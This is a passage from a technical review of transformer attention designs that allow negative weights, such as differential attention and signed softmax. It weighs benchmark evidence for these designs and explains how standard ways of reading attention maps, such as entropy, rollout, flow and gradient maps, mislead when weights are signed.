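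The Integral Transformer leads softmax by 1.4 points at 125M and 1.7 points at 1.2B, and these leads are harder to attribute to the choice of questions. But each model was trained only once, and results at 125M vary considerably with the settings. Raising the number of heads from 8 to 16 lowered the softmax model's average from 39.8% to 39.3%, and 32 heads lowered it to 38.8%. The Integral Transformer ranged from 39.6% to 41.2% across the combinations of heads and sets of scores that Kobyzev and colleagues tried. They report the best combination as their main result, while the signed designs used settings recommended by the designs' inventors. At 1.2B they kept the settings they had chosen at 125M, so the lead there is better evidence that the Integral Transformer helps.

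The gap of about one point between the Integral Transformer and differential attention still isn't evidence that negative weights hurt. The two designs also differ in how they compute scores, how flat their maps are at the start and whether they normalise each head's output, as differential attention does. Any of these differences could account for the gap. The Integral Transformer appears to be softmax attention with a different starting scale, and its lead over ordinary softmax, which has no negative weights either, is larger than its lead over differential attention.

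Other comparisons are inconclusive. In Kong and colleagues' tests, a model with differential attention averaged 42.9% over 11 benchmarks, and a Llama-type model averaged 42.4%. Differential attention lowered the BoolQ score from 60.5% to 54.0% in their tests but raised it from 57.1% to 62.9% in the 125M comparison. Such large changes in opposite directions suggest that we can learn little about attention from the BoolQ scores of models this small.

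Huang and colleagues trained models of about 162 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and report a higher validation loss for differential attention (3.194) than for softmax (3.120). Average accuracy was almost identical, at 40.2% and 40.1%, despite the clear gap in reported loss. Their table also lists the same loss, to four decimal places, for differential attention and an unrelated design without negative weights, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

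### Long texts

The scores on long texts are the best evidence that subtraction might do harm. Kobyzev and colleagues tested their 1.2B models on 16 long-text datasets from LongBench. The models had been trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a change to the position encoding let them process about four times that length without further training. Differential attention scored lower than softmax on 11 of the 16 datasets. The Integral Transformer had the highest score on 11 (the paper's text gives 12). The unweighted averages across the datasets are 8.6 for softmax, 7.6 for differential attention and 11.8 for the Integral Transformer.

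All three averages are very low, and the individual results are erratic. On one set of document questions, softmax scored 28.3 and the other two designs each scored about 18.7. On one set of dialogue summaries, softmax and differential attention scored below 1, while the Integral Transformer scored 13.7. Scores this low may depend mainly on how each model handles positions it never saw in training. The flatter starting maps and the position encoding of the Integral Transformer could matter a lot here, and neither involves the sign of a weight.

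Huang and colleagues got a different result after briefly training further on longer texts. Their differential model beat softmax on three of four long-text datasets. Three of the four datasets are also in LongBench. In both studies, differential attention did better on summaries of meetings and worse on summaries of government reports. The results differ for questions on scientific papers, where differential attention lowered the score from 9.2 to 8.0 in the first study and raised it from 8.8 to 11.2 in the second.

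A comparison using threshold differential attention comes closer to isolating the effect of negative weights. Huang and colleagues trained it with and without the subtracted map, which is what makes negative weights possible. The version with subtraction had a slightly lower validation loss (3.119 against 3.132), and each version did better on two of the four long-text datasets. Negative weights did no visible harm here, although the second map also makes the head more expressive, which could mask some harm. Neither version has much of a sink, so the comparison does not show what happens when a model subtracts a [BOS] token that it would otherwise rely on.

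One could test this directly by training the same signed design with and without a rule that keeps the weight on [BOS] at zero or above, repeating each run several times. For signed softmax, the rule would also remove much of the freedom to flip a head's signs, so the sign of another token's weight would start to be meaningful relative to [BOS].

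## Does subtraction make attention maps a clearer guide to relevant tokens?

*Differential Transformer* introduced subtraction to reduce what it calls attention noise, the weight that softmax heads put on irrelevant text. This noise can obscure the right answer. If subtraction removes it, the attention map should be easier to read, because large weights would mark the relevant tokens and a reader could ignore the rest.

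### The amplifier analogy

The design borrows its main idea from the differential amplifier, a circuit that amplifies only the difference between its two inputs. Two wires running side by side pick up much the same hum from nearby power lines, so the hum cancels out. Engineers call this shared interference common-mode noise. In the analogy, the two softmax maps are the wires, and the weight on irrelevant tokens is the hum.

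The analogy to a differential amplifier holds only if both maps contain the same noise. An engineer can lay two wires together so that they pick up the same interference, but nothing in differential attention ensures that the two maps share their noise. Training adjusts both maps using the same prediction errors and doesn't assign noise to the second one. The 2025 conference slides for *Differential Transformer* present this as a strength: "No human priors. Let the model decide."

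*Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) gives a proof that subtraction raises the signal-to-noise ratio. The proof assumes that both maps share the same background noise, but it doesn't show that trained models meet this assumption.

A short calculation shows how similar the noise has to be. Suppose that the weights on irrelevant tokens have the same average μ and the same standard deviation σ in both maps, and that their correlation across tokens is ρ. After the subtraction, the weights on those tokens have

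$$\text{average} = (1-\lambda)\,\mu, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\rho}$$

At a λ of 0.8, the average weight on irrelevant text falls to a fifth of its former value, whatever the correlation ρ between the two maps' noise. The standard deviation falls only if ρ is above λ/2, which is 0.4 here, and it grows by 28% if the noise is uncorrelated. The total weight on irrelevant text can therefore shrink a great deal while the individual weights stay as uneven as before or become more so.

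The slides give a second aim, making the map sparse. Softmax never produces an exact zero, and it needs widely spaced scores to get close to zero. Such scores can make training unstable. Subtraction can produce a zero from two moderate weights. The scores in the 3-billion-parameter models fit this account. The largest score before softmax was 318 in the standard transformer and 39 in the differential one, although the medians were similar, at 5.4 and 3.3.

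### The retrieval test

The main evidence for noise cancelling comes from a test in which a model has to find facts in a long text. The researchers inserted sentences that each gave a city a "magic number", then asked the model for the numbers of one or two cities. They put the answer at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between, and scattered the other cities' sentences at random as distractors.

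When the answer was at the end of the text, the differential model's attention to it was 0.40, compared with 0.09 for the softmax model. Its attention to irrelevant text was 0.01, compared with 0.49. The differential model also attended more to the answer and less to irrelevant text when the answer was elsewhere.

The differential model was also better at the task. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, both models were always right when the text contained only one number. But when the text contained six numbers and the models had to retrieve two, the differential model was right 85% of the time and the softmax model 55%. Each accuracy was measured on 250 test cases, so the 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

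The differential model also made fewer unsupported statements on all six sets of summaries and questions tested, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On summaries of several news articles, 61% of its outputs were accurate, compared with 42% for the softmax model. *Differential Transformer* suggests better focus on the relevant text as a possible reason, but these scores measure the model's answers, not what its heads attended to.

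### How the weights on irrelevant text can add up to nearly zero

The paper describes the attention figures only as "normalized attention scores". The method of normalisation hardly matters for a softmax map, because each row already sums to one, but it can greatly affect the result for a signed map.

In a hypothetical row, λ is 0.8, so the weights sum to 0.2. The answer has a weight of 0.080, and four irrelevant tokens have weights of 0.150, −0.140, 0.092 and −0.100. The remaining 0.118 is on another part of the prompt, such as the question. One could normalise this row in at least three ways.

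| Method | Answer | Irrelevant text | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the signed weights by the row sum | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Drop the negative weights, then divide by the total | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Take absolute values, then divide by the total | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Dividing by the row sum gives exactly the published figures of 0.40 and 0.01, even though every irrelevant token in this row has a larger absolute weight than the answer. The division also multiplies each weight by five, so the answer's 0.40 comes from an original weight slightly below the softmax model's 0.09. This scaling is defensible because the original design normalises each head's output, which removes the effect of a row's overall size, but adding weights of opposite sign is harder to defend.

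Whether the irrelevant tokens cancel depends on their value vectors. If all four vectors were the same, the head would pass on almost nothing from them. If the vectors were equally long but unrelated, the irrelevant tokens' combined contribution would be about three times as long as the answer's.

This example doesn't show that the published figures arose this way. If the researchers used absolute values, a figure of 0.01 would be strong evidence that the map is clean. Averaging signed weights over heads or layers could cause further cancellation, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers combined the weights.

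*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) gives an explicit formula for a similar measurement. It examines pairs of ordinary softmax heads in a speech recognition model whose outputs point in opposite directions, so that each pair acts roughly like one differential head. It measures how sharply a pair attends by dropping the negative weights and computing the share of the total positive weight that falls on the relevant stretch of audio. Positive and negative weights can't cancel in this measure, but a pair with large negative weights on irrelevant audio would still get a perfect score if it had no positive weights there.

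Version 2 of the Differential Transformer rests on the assumption that ordinary training rarely produces two heads that subtract from each other, though it did produce these pairs.

### Few weights are close to zero

The original differential model's parameters were not public, so Kong and colleagues trained their own on about 30 billion tokens. Their model's two softmax maps overlapped less on the 5% of tokens with the most attention than on the rest, as expected if subtraction cancels noise.

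A token in the top 5% by attention is not necessarily relevant, since an attention sink such as [BOS] would normally be in that group.

Subtraction can also remove useful information that the maps share. *DINT Transformer* (2025) adds a score for each token's importance to the text as a whole, to help differential attention capture global dependencies. It also normalises the rows again.

Subtraction mostly failed to produce the intended sparse maps in Kong and colleagues' model. Except in the bottom layers, the differential model had fewer weights with absolute values below a small threshold than a softmax model did. Entropy also indicated that its attention was more spread out.

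Sinks may explain part of this difference. If a softmax head puts 95% of its weight on [BOS], its map counts as very sparse even if it doesn't concentrate on relevant tokens. A differential map can therefore be less sparse than a softmax map and still separate the answer from the distractors better. The two findings also come from models of very different sizes, and Kong and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

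Results from image models are similar. *DnA* (2026) compared visualisations for several designs and judged that differential attention improved on softmax but "retains substantial background noise". This evidence is weaker because *DnA* proposes a rival design and its visualisations combine attention with gradients.

### Heads that differ more from one another

Subtraction also seems to make the heads less alike. Kong and colleagues found larger cosine distances between the heads' attention maps in the differential model. Halving the number of heads in a softmax model and doubling their width, as the differential design does, did not have this effect.

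Part of the increase could come from removing a shared sink. Suppose one head puts 0.8 of its weight on [BOS] and 0.2 on one word, while another puts 0.8 on [BOS] and 0.2 on a different word. The cosine similarity between their attention rows is 0.94, so they look almost identical. Without [BOS], it is zero. Cancelling the sink would therefore make the heads look much more diverse even if they attended to the same words as before.

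Comparing the heads' outputs gives better evidence, and it again showed less overlap between heads in the differential model. The heads were also closer to equal in importance. This may be good for the model, but a reader has to look at more heads and can't treat one map as typical of the rest.

### Negative weights on words that matter

Kong and colleagues concluded that differential attention adds expressive power as well as removing noise, because a head can give a token a negative weight, whereas noise cancelling would only bring the weight to zero. They drew partly on Lv and colleagues' argument about the OV matrix.

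Their examples support the idea that the model still uses tokens with negative weights. Besides the sentence with the negative weight on *John*, they show sarcastic sentences in which the negative weight fell on the expression not meant literally, while a softmax model gave the same words high positive weights.

Kong and colleagues describe tokens with negative weights as highly irrelevant, but a model can't recognise sarcasm without the words that carry it. Someone who dismissed the negative cells as cancelled noise would miss the phrase the interpretation depends on. But the examples don't establish what the negative weights do, because they are only a few selected maps and the researchers did not test whether changing the weights changed the prediction.

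Differential attention may also help in ways that have little to do with picking out relevant tokens. Kong and colleagues found that their differential model trained more smoothly than the softmax model, and that fixing λ removed much of this advantage.

The original ablations are consistent with such an explanation. In the 1.4-billion-parameter models, differential attention lowered the loss by 0.018 (2.0%) on tokens that the model could recall from earlier in the text and by 0.025 (0.8%) on all others. The relative reduction was larger on recallable tokens, so better use of context probably matters, but the model also improved on tokens that it could not recall from the text.

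### Adding maps instead of subtracting them

Ghoshal, Buckchash and colleagues (2026), in *NDT*, reject the noise-cancelling account. They propose that two maps help because each can specialise, one perhaps in words such as *excellent* and the other in modifiers such as *not*. On this view, a model should add the maps. Their Non-Differential Transformer uses

$$\operatorname{softmax}(S_0) + \lambda_1\operatorname{softmax}(S_1) + \dots + \lambda_{N-1}\operatorname{softmax}(S_{N-1})$$

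where each S is a separate table of scores and N is 2, 3 or 4. If the factors lie between 0 and 1, no weight can be negative.

They tested the idea on sentiment analysis, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. Their models had two layers and 0.8 to 8.6 million parameters. They tried 12 variants, which differed in the number of maps and the range allowed for the factors. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Adding two maps" is the variant with factors between 0 and 1, which has the same number of parameters as the differential model.

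| Dataset | Softmax | Differential attention | Adding two maps | Best of 12 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 83.99 | 84.20 | 85.56 | 85.56 |
| SST-2 sentences | 90.85 | 91.53 | 91.74 | 91.85 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.73 | 60.50 | 60.36 | 60.82 |
| Financial tweets | 81.99 | 82.33 | 80.90 | 83.33 |
| Average | 79.39 | 79.64 | 79.64 | 80.39 |

Ghoshal and colleagues emphasise the best variant for each dataset, which beats differential attention by 0.3 to 1.4 points, but choosing the best of 12 results favours their design. When both designs use two maps, adding does better on two datasets, subtracting does better on the other two, and the averages are identical. The tweet dataset also provides little evidence either way, because its test set has only 1,194 tweets and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

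The best variant on Yelp subtracted maps. Its factors could range from −1 to 1, and all were negative after training. On the film reviews, a two-map variant with negative factors scored 85.33%, almost the same as the 85.56% for adding maps.

The negative factors seem to have hardly changed during training, so they don't show that training favoured subtraction. In the first layer of the four-map variant, they were −0.2000, −0.1604 and −0.1282 for film reviews and −0.1996, −0.1599 and −0.1282 for tweets. In both sets, each factor after the first is about four fifths of the one before, which looks like a pattern of starting values. For the same reason, the factors are weak evidence that the maps specialise, although Ghoshal and colleagues interpret them that way.

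These results suggest that a second map can help a small sentiment model even when it doesn't cancel noise. They don't refute the noise-cancelling account for long texts full of distractors, where the evidence for it is strongest. Adding maps may also work less well in language models, since Kobyzev and colleagues got poor results when they averaged two softmax maps in every layer.

A model can also get better at retrieval without a second attention map. Kong and colleagues adapted existing softmax models with a method called DEX, which subtracts a learned transformation of each selected head's output from that output. The attention map remains an ordinary softmax map. With eight numbers hidden in the text, the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 66.9% to 78.3%. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the adapted model had trained on 887 million more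 tokens than the original.

To see what had changed, they calculated which attention weights would have produced the new outputs from the original value vectors. By this measure, average attention to the answer rose from 0.06 to 0.19. But a long text has many more tokens than a value vector has entries, so many different sets of weights would produce the same output, and the main method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. The results of a second method agreed closely, which makes the rise more credible, but the weights are still not unique. The softmax map would not show this change, because the subtraction happens after the head has applied its weights.

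The retrieval test therefore gives some reason to trust a large positive weight more in a differential map than in a softmax map when looking for an answer among distractors. It doesn't justify ignoring the other cells, since many of them aren't close to zero and fall on words the model needs.

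## Which methods of reading attention maps fail when weights are negative?

Researchers usually read an attention map by colouring it, averaging it with other heads' maps, reducing each row to one number or multiplying the maps of successive layers. These methods rely on softmax making the weights in each row non-negative and sum to one, but most still produce a plausible-looking result when some weights are negative.

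### Heat maps and averages over heads

A pale-to-dark heat map suits softmax because the palest cells belong to tokens that the head hardly used. A differential head with a λ of 0.6, however, can produce almost exactly a row of 100 tokens with one weight of 0.6, one of −0.2 and 98 zeros. If the colour scale runs from the lowest value to the highest, the token with −0.2 gets the palest cell, although its weight is the second largest by magnitude. The 98 zeros look darker because they sit a quarter of the way up the scale. If the scale starts at zero instead, the −0.2 looks the same as a zero.

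A scale with two colours and white at zero solves this. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, divide each image's scores by the largest absolute score in that image, then draw positive scores in red and negative ones in blue. The colours are therefore comparable only within an image.

Applying softmax to a finished map is a worse solution. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) does this to display the "hidden attention" of Mamba, a type of language model without ordinary attention heads. In the row of 100 tokens, softmax would turn 0.6 into 0.018, −0.2 into 0.008 and each zero into 0.010, so the row would look almost uniform.

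Averaging attention maps over heads requires that a given weight means the same in every head. In signed softmax it doesn't, because flipping the signs of both a head's weights and its output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. Suppose one head has the weights 0.23, −0.63, 0.05 and 0.09, and another has the weights −0.23, 0.63, −0.05 and −0.09, with the same value vectors and an output matrix of opposite sign. The average of their weights is zero in every cell, yet both heads add the same vector to the reading token.

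Measures of similarity between heads have the same problem. The cosine distance between these two maps is 2, the largest possible, although the heads do the same thing. The cosine distances that Kong and colleagues reported for differential attention are more reliable, since a λ below 1 prevents two maps from being exact negatives of each other.

Averaging maps across heads can also mislead when some heads have larger weights than others. If λ is 0.8, one differential head might have a single weight of 0.2, and another might have weights of 0.9 and −0.7. Both rows sum to 0.2, and the original design's normalisation gives both output vectors the same length, but the average map would mostly show the second head because its weights are larger.

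### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For shares p_j that add up to one, it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The entropy of attention weights is zero if one token has all the weight and ln 100, or 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if 100 tokens have equal shares. A negative weight has no real logarithm, so researchers have to convert signed weights into shares first, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

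Kobyzev and colleagues subtracted the lowest weight in the row from every weight, then divided by the new total. In the row of 100 tokens, the subtraction turns 0.6 into 0.8, −0.2 into 0 and each of the 98 zeros into 0.2. The 98 tokens that had zero weight then hold 96% of the total and the entropy is 4.57, so the head appears to attend to almost all tokens equally. Kong and colleagues instead divided the absolute weights by their total, which gives the two tokens with nonzero weights shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and an entropy of 0.56.

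Even a very small negative weight can have this effect. If the −0.2 were −0.01, subtracting the minimum would give 3.49 and taking absolute values would give 0.08. With no negative weight, both would give zero. Subtracting the minimum also causes more distortion in longer texts, because it raises the weight of every unused token.

Subtracting the minimum also gives different results for equivalent signed softmax heads. For example, a row with weights of 0.98 and −0.02 and 98 weights near zero has an entropy of 3.68 by this method, but flipping every sign raises it to 4.60. With absolute values, the entropy is 0.10 in both cases.

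Kobyzev and colleagues measured entropy for the last token of each candidate answer in their 125M models. Signed softmax and differential attention had the highest values, softmax had the lowest, and the Integral Transformer was in between in most layers. The comparison between softmax and the Integral Transformer probably holds. Neither has negative weights, so the subtraction changes little, and its small effect is to make flat rows look less flat. The high values for the two signed designs are unreliable because the method alone could have produced them. The conclusions that the Integral Transformer spreads its attention less than those designs do, and that this intermediate spread is best for performance, are unreliable for the same reason.

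Kong and colleagues' finding that differential attention has higher entropy than softmax still holds as a statement about the sizes of the weights. They also reported higher entropy for the two softmax maps taken separately, which contain no negative weights. For signed softmax, the flawed measurement is the only evidence that attention is widely spread.

Sinks distort entropy, just as they distort sparsity. A softmax row with 0.95 of its weight on [BOS] and the rest spread evenly over 99 other tokens has an entropy of 0.43 nats, compared with 4.60 when [BOS] is excluded. A fair comparison of focus would leave out the sink in both models and use absolute values for the remaining tokens.

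### Totals for types of token

Kobyzev and colleagues also compared how much attention their 1.2-billion-parameter models give to four types of token. They added up each head's weights by type and averaged the totals over texts. They then applied softmax to the four averages so that the results would sum to one.

That last step shrinks the differences, especially in a differential model, because its totals are smaller to begin with. The table shows two hypothetical heads that divide their attention in the same proportions. The differential head has a λ of 0.8, so its totals are a fifth as large as the other head's.

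| Type of token | Softmax head, total | After softmax | Differential head, total | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special tokens and punctuation | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Content words | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Function words | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Numbers, symbols and others | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

Both heads give special tokens and punctuation 14 times as much weight as numbers and symbols. The extra softmax reduces this ratio to 1.9 for the softmax head and 1.14 for the differential head, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the differential head has moved attention from special tokens to words. For a softmax model, each type's share after the extra softmax is always between 0.175 and 0.475.

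Kobyzev and colleagues conclude from their plot that differential attention sharply shifts attention towards informative words. Some shift may well be real, but the plot can't show how large it is. Softmax preserves the order of the totals within a single head, so if special tokens rank below content words in a differential head, their signed total really is lower. But a signed total can be lower because weights such as 0.3 and −0.3 cancel. Dividing the absolute weight on each token type by the row's total absolute weight would avoid both problems.

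### Thresholds for sinks

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* counts attention sinks by averaging each head's weight on the first token over all reading tokens and checking whether the average exceeds 0.3. The paper uses this threshold because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length, but notes that there is no principled way to find the best one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports results at both 0.3 and 0.4. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* applies 0.3 to hidden attention as well.

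The test relies on weights between 0 and 1. With signed softmax, a head whose weight on the first token is always about 0.9 passes, but one whose weight is always about −0.9 fails. A head that alternates between 0.6 and −0.6 also fails, because its average is zero. In differential attention with a λ of 0.8, a head could put its whole row sum on the first token and still fail, because that sum is only 0.2.

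*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tested designs that multiply queries and keys without an exponential, which can produce negative weights. It replaced the weights with shares of their total absolute value, so that positive and negative weights could not cancel. Only 0 to 0.74% of heads then had a sink, compared with 18.18% in the softmax model. A low count doesn't require negative weights, since a design with sigmoid weights, which are always positive but don't have to sum to one, had sinks in 0.44% of heads. The same shares would work for signed softmax, although it differs a good deal from these designs.

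### Attention rollout

Because lower layers mix the tokens' vectors, a map from a higher layer doesn't show which input words the model used. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in layer *l* to get a map W_l and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection (the path that carries each token's vector past the heads unchanged). It then multiplies the results for all layers:

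$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Rollout treats a weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. A path with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 carries 0.18 of the information, and an input token's final score is the sum over all paths that lead to it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention and rollout on a six-layer softmax model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment model, where they used gradients for comparison instead, the correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13. Rollout's success therefore depends heavily on the model and task, even with softmax.

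Negative weights can't be read as proportions. In a left-to-right model, a signed softmax head gives the first token a weight of 1 or −1 in its own row. With one head per layer, the token's entry in A_l is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if the weight is positive and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 if it is negative. Under rollout, the 0 means that nothing of the token reaches the next layer, although the two heads can produce the same output if their value vectors also have opposite signs.

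The signs also multiply along a path. Two weights of −0.5 in successive layers give a product of 0.25, but negating one head's queries and output matrix changes the product to −0.25 without changing the network's output. In differential attention, the row sums also shrink. At a λ of 0.8, each row of W_l sums to 0.2 and each row of A_l to 0.6, so after 12 layers the scores in a row sum to about 0.002.

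Critics had already faulted rollout in softmax models. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), it ignores the nonlinear steps between layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that it can't separate positive from negative contributions, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. A weight's sign doesn't show whether its contribution is positive or negative, because the OV matrix can reverse the contribution's direction.

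### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest possible flow from a token in a high layer to each input token. A path with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 can carry 0.3, the capacity of its narrowest pipe. On the verb task, flow did about as well as rollout in the last layer, with a correlation of 0.70.

Attention flow fails with negative weights. Abnar and Zuidema require the size of the flow through a pipe not to exceed the pipe's capacity, |f| ≤ c. If c is −0.2, no flow meets this condition, not even zero. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) states the condition without the absolute value, as f ≤ c. A capacity of −0.2 would then force a flow of at least 0.2 in the reverse direction, which has no sensible meaning for attention.

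Setting negative capacities to zero makes the flow calculation possible but removes every token that the head subtracts. Taking absolute values keeps those tokens but doesn't account for cancellation. If two paths carry the same vector with weights of 0.3 and −0.3, flow gives the input token a score of 0.6, even though the two contributions sum to zero.

### Four ways to repair a map

Most of these failures have the same four possible repairs. The table shows each repair applied to the three-token row 0, 0.42, −0.22, which comes from two softmax maps with λ = 0.8.

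| Token | Signed weight | Absolute value | Clipped at zero | Positive map / negative map | First softmax map / 0.8 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.08 |
| C | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 / 0.22 | 0.10 / 0.32 |

Absolute values work best for entropy, sink counts and averages over signed softmax heads, because they are the same for a head and its mirror image, but they don't show that the head treats B and C in opposite ways.

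Clipping negative weights to zero makes C look unused and B look like the only token that matters. It is especially misleading for signed softmax. In the row 0.23, −0.63, 0.05, 0.09, clipping removes the token with the largest weight by magnitude. In an equivalent head with every sign flipped, clipping keeps only that token, so the two heads' maps have no token in common.

Separate maps for positive and negative weights preserve all the information in a single row of attention weights. But averaging these maps across signed softmax heads can mislead, because one head's positive map can correspond to another's negative map.

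Only the two softmax maps show that A's zero comes from cancellation. Neither map has negative entries, so a researcher can compute entropy and sink counts on each as usual. But the researcher then has to compare two maps per head, both of which may have sinks, and scale the second by λ to see the net effect. Signed softmax has no such pair of maps. The closest equivalent is the table of raw query-key scores, which at least shows which tokens are close to the jump at zero.

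### Measures that include the value vector

None of these repairs shows what a token adds to the head's output. Norm-based analysis, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the output matrix to the token's value vector, multiplies by the attention weight, and takes the length of the result. A length has no sign, so this measure is the same for a signed softmax head and its mirror image, but it leaves out the vector's direction.

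The contribution weights of Cunningham and Muça Cirone include direction. If ṽ_j is the value vector of token *j* after the output matrix, and o_i is the head's output for reading token *i*, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The angle brackets stand for a dot product. The contribution weights in each row sum to one, and a negative weight means that the token's contribution opposes the head's output.

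The two tokens in the earlier example have weights of 0.6 and −0.2. In this version, the first has the value vector (1, 0) after multiplication by the output matrix, and the second could have either of two vectors.

| Vector of the token with weight −0.2 | Head's output | Norm-based scores | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | (1.0, −0.2) | 0.60 and 0.45 | 0.58 and 0.42 |
| (2, 1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.60 and 0.45 | 1.50 and −0.50 |

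The token with the negative weight supplies 42% of the output in the upper row and opposes the output in the lower row, but the attention map and the norm-based scores are the same in both.

Contribution weights also solve the problem of mirror images, because negating a head's queries and output matrix changes the sign of both a_ij and ṽ_j and leaves their product the same. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define a second version that compares each token with the output of the whole layer, which makes different heads comparable. To use this version with the original differential attention, a researcher would have to include each head's normalisation.

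The evidence for the measure comes from softmax models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors of selected tokens to zero in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the tokens with the largest contribution weights by absolute value raised perplexity more than removing those with the largest attention weights or norm-based scores. Removing the lowest-ranked tokens did less damage. A separate analysis of tokens after the first suggests that direction matters a good deal even when no attention weight is negative. Attention weight and vector length together explained 58% of the variation in contribution weights, while attention weight and direction explained 83%.

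Signed weights worsen a weakness of the measure, which is that it divides by the squared length of the head's output. Subtraction can make that length very small, so the contribution weights can be huge, such as 50 and −49, even when the head adds almost nothing. The sign of a contribution weight is also relative only to the head's own output, so a positive weight can still lower the probability of the right answer.

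### Gradient-based maps

Gradients relate a weight to a particular prediction. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each attention weight by its gradient, the rate at which a chosen class's score changes as that weight increases. They set negative products to zero, average over heads and combine the layers much as rollout does. Their 2020 method is similar but replaces the weight with a relevance score passed back through the network.

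Cui and colleagues describe the 2021 method with a slightly different formula that sets negative gradients to zero before the multiplication. This change doesn't affect the results for softmax, but the two versions give different results when weights are negative.

| Weight | Gradient | Product | Clip the product | Clip the gradient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
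| −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| −0.2 | −3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the last row of the table, the head helps the prediction by subtracting a token. Clipping the product keeps this effect, but clipping the gradient first discards it and keeps the harmful effect from the row above. Researchers should therefore multiply before clipping on a signed map. The product also stays the same when a signed softmax head is replaced by its mirror image, because the weight and its gradient both change sign.

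Setting negative values to zero discards all the evidence against a prediction, even when it is done only after multiplying the attention weights by their gradients. Cui and colleagues asked why researchers used only positive values, and compared them with absolute gradients and with complete gradients, which keep both signs. They used image transformers with softmax attention, so the negative values came from the gradients. Absolute gradients highlighted objects but couldn't distinguish one class from another. Complete gradients worked well for pictures with two kinds of object, such as a zebra and an elephant, marking one as evidence for the class and the other as evidence against it.

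Complete gradients gave poor results when the picture contained a single object. Cui and colleagues argue that the model's 999 other classes then pull the gradient in many directions at once. To solve this, they chose one alternative class and explained the difference between the two scores. In one picture labelled as a kite, the model treated the white head of a bald eagle as a feature of kites. The training images for kites included many bald eagles.

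They also ran a masking test on 5,000 images. Complete gradients did about as well as positive ones when they masked the most relevant parts first, and clearly better when they masked the least relevant parts first. However, they had added a zebra to every image to provide an alternative class. Masking the zebra first helps the model recognise the other object, so the test favours a method that can give the zebra a negative score.

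Keeping negative products creates a new problem when a method multiplies them across layers. If a token harms the prediction in two successive layers, with a product of −0.5 in each, its combined score is 0.25, so the token appears to help. Keeping the signed products separate for each layer is safer.

### A procedure for reading a signed map

1. Find out which design each layer uses, since many signed models keep softmax in some layers. For differential attention, record λ and check that it is below 1. Then compute the row sum and the negative mass.
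2. Draw each head separately, with two colours and white at zero. For differential attention, also draw the first softmax map and λ times the second, so that cancelled tokens are visible. For signed softmax, ignore the signs of faint cells.
3. Use absolute values for entropy, sink counts and totals by type of token, and report results with and without special tokens.
4. Compute the contribution weights, along with the length of the head's output. If the output is very short, large contribution weights mean little.
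5. Choose two possible answers, such as *Mary* and *John*, and multiply each weight by the gradient of the difference between their logits. Keep the sign. This gives an estimate of whether the head's use of a token favours one answer over the other.
6. Test the estimate with an ablation, which removes something from the model and measures the change in its output. Set the token's weight in that head to zero while keeping the other weights fixed, and record how the difference between the two logits changes. Then block the token before the head computes its weights, so that the others can adjust. For token A in the three-token row, only the second ablation has any effect, because the token's weight is already zero. Repeat both on many texts, and compare the results with those for other tokens whose absolute weights are similar.

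## Can an architecture make a signed weight an exact contribution?

In an ordinary transformer, a researcher must combine a signed weight with value vectors, gradients and ablations to find what a token contributes. A Backpack language model removes much of that work, because its last step is a weighted sum of vectors that are the same in every text. Each vector therefore has a fixed score for each word, and multiplying that score by the weight gives exactly what the token adds to the word's logit.

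### How a Backpack predicts

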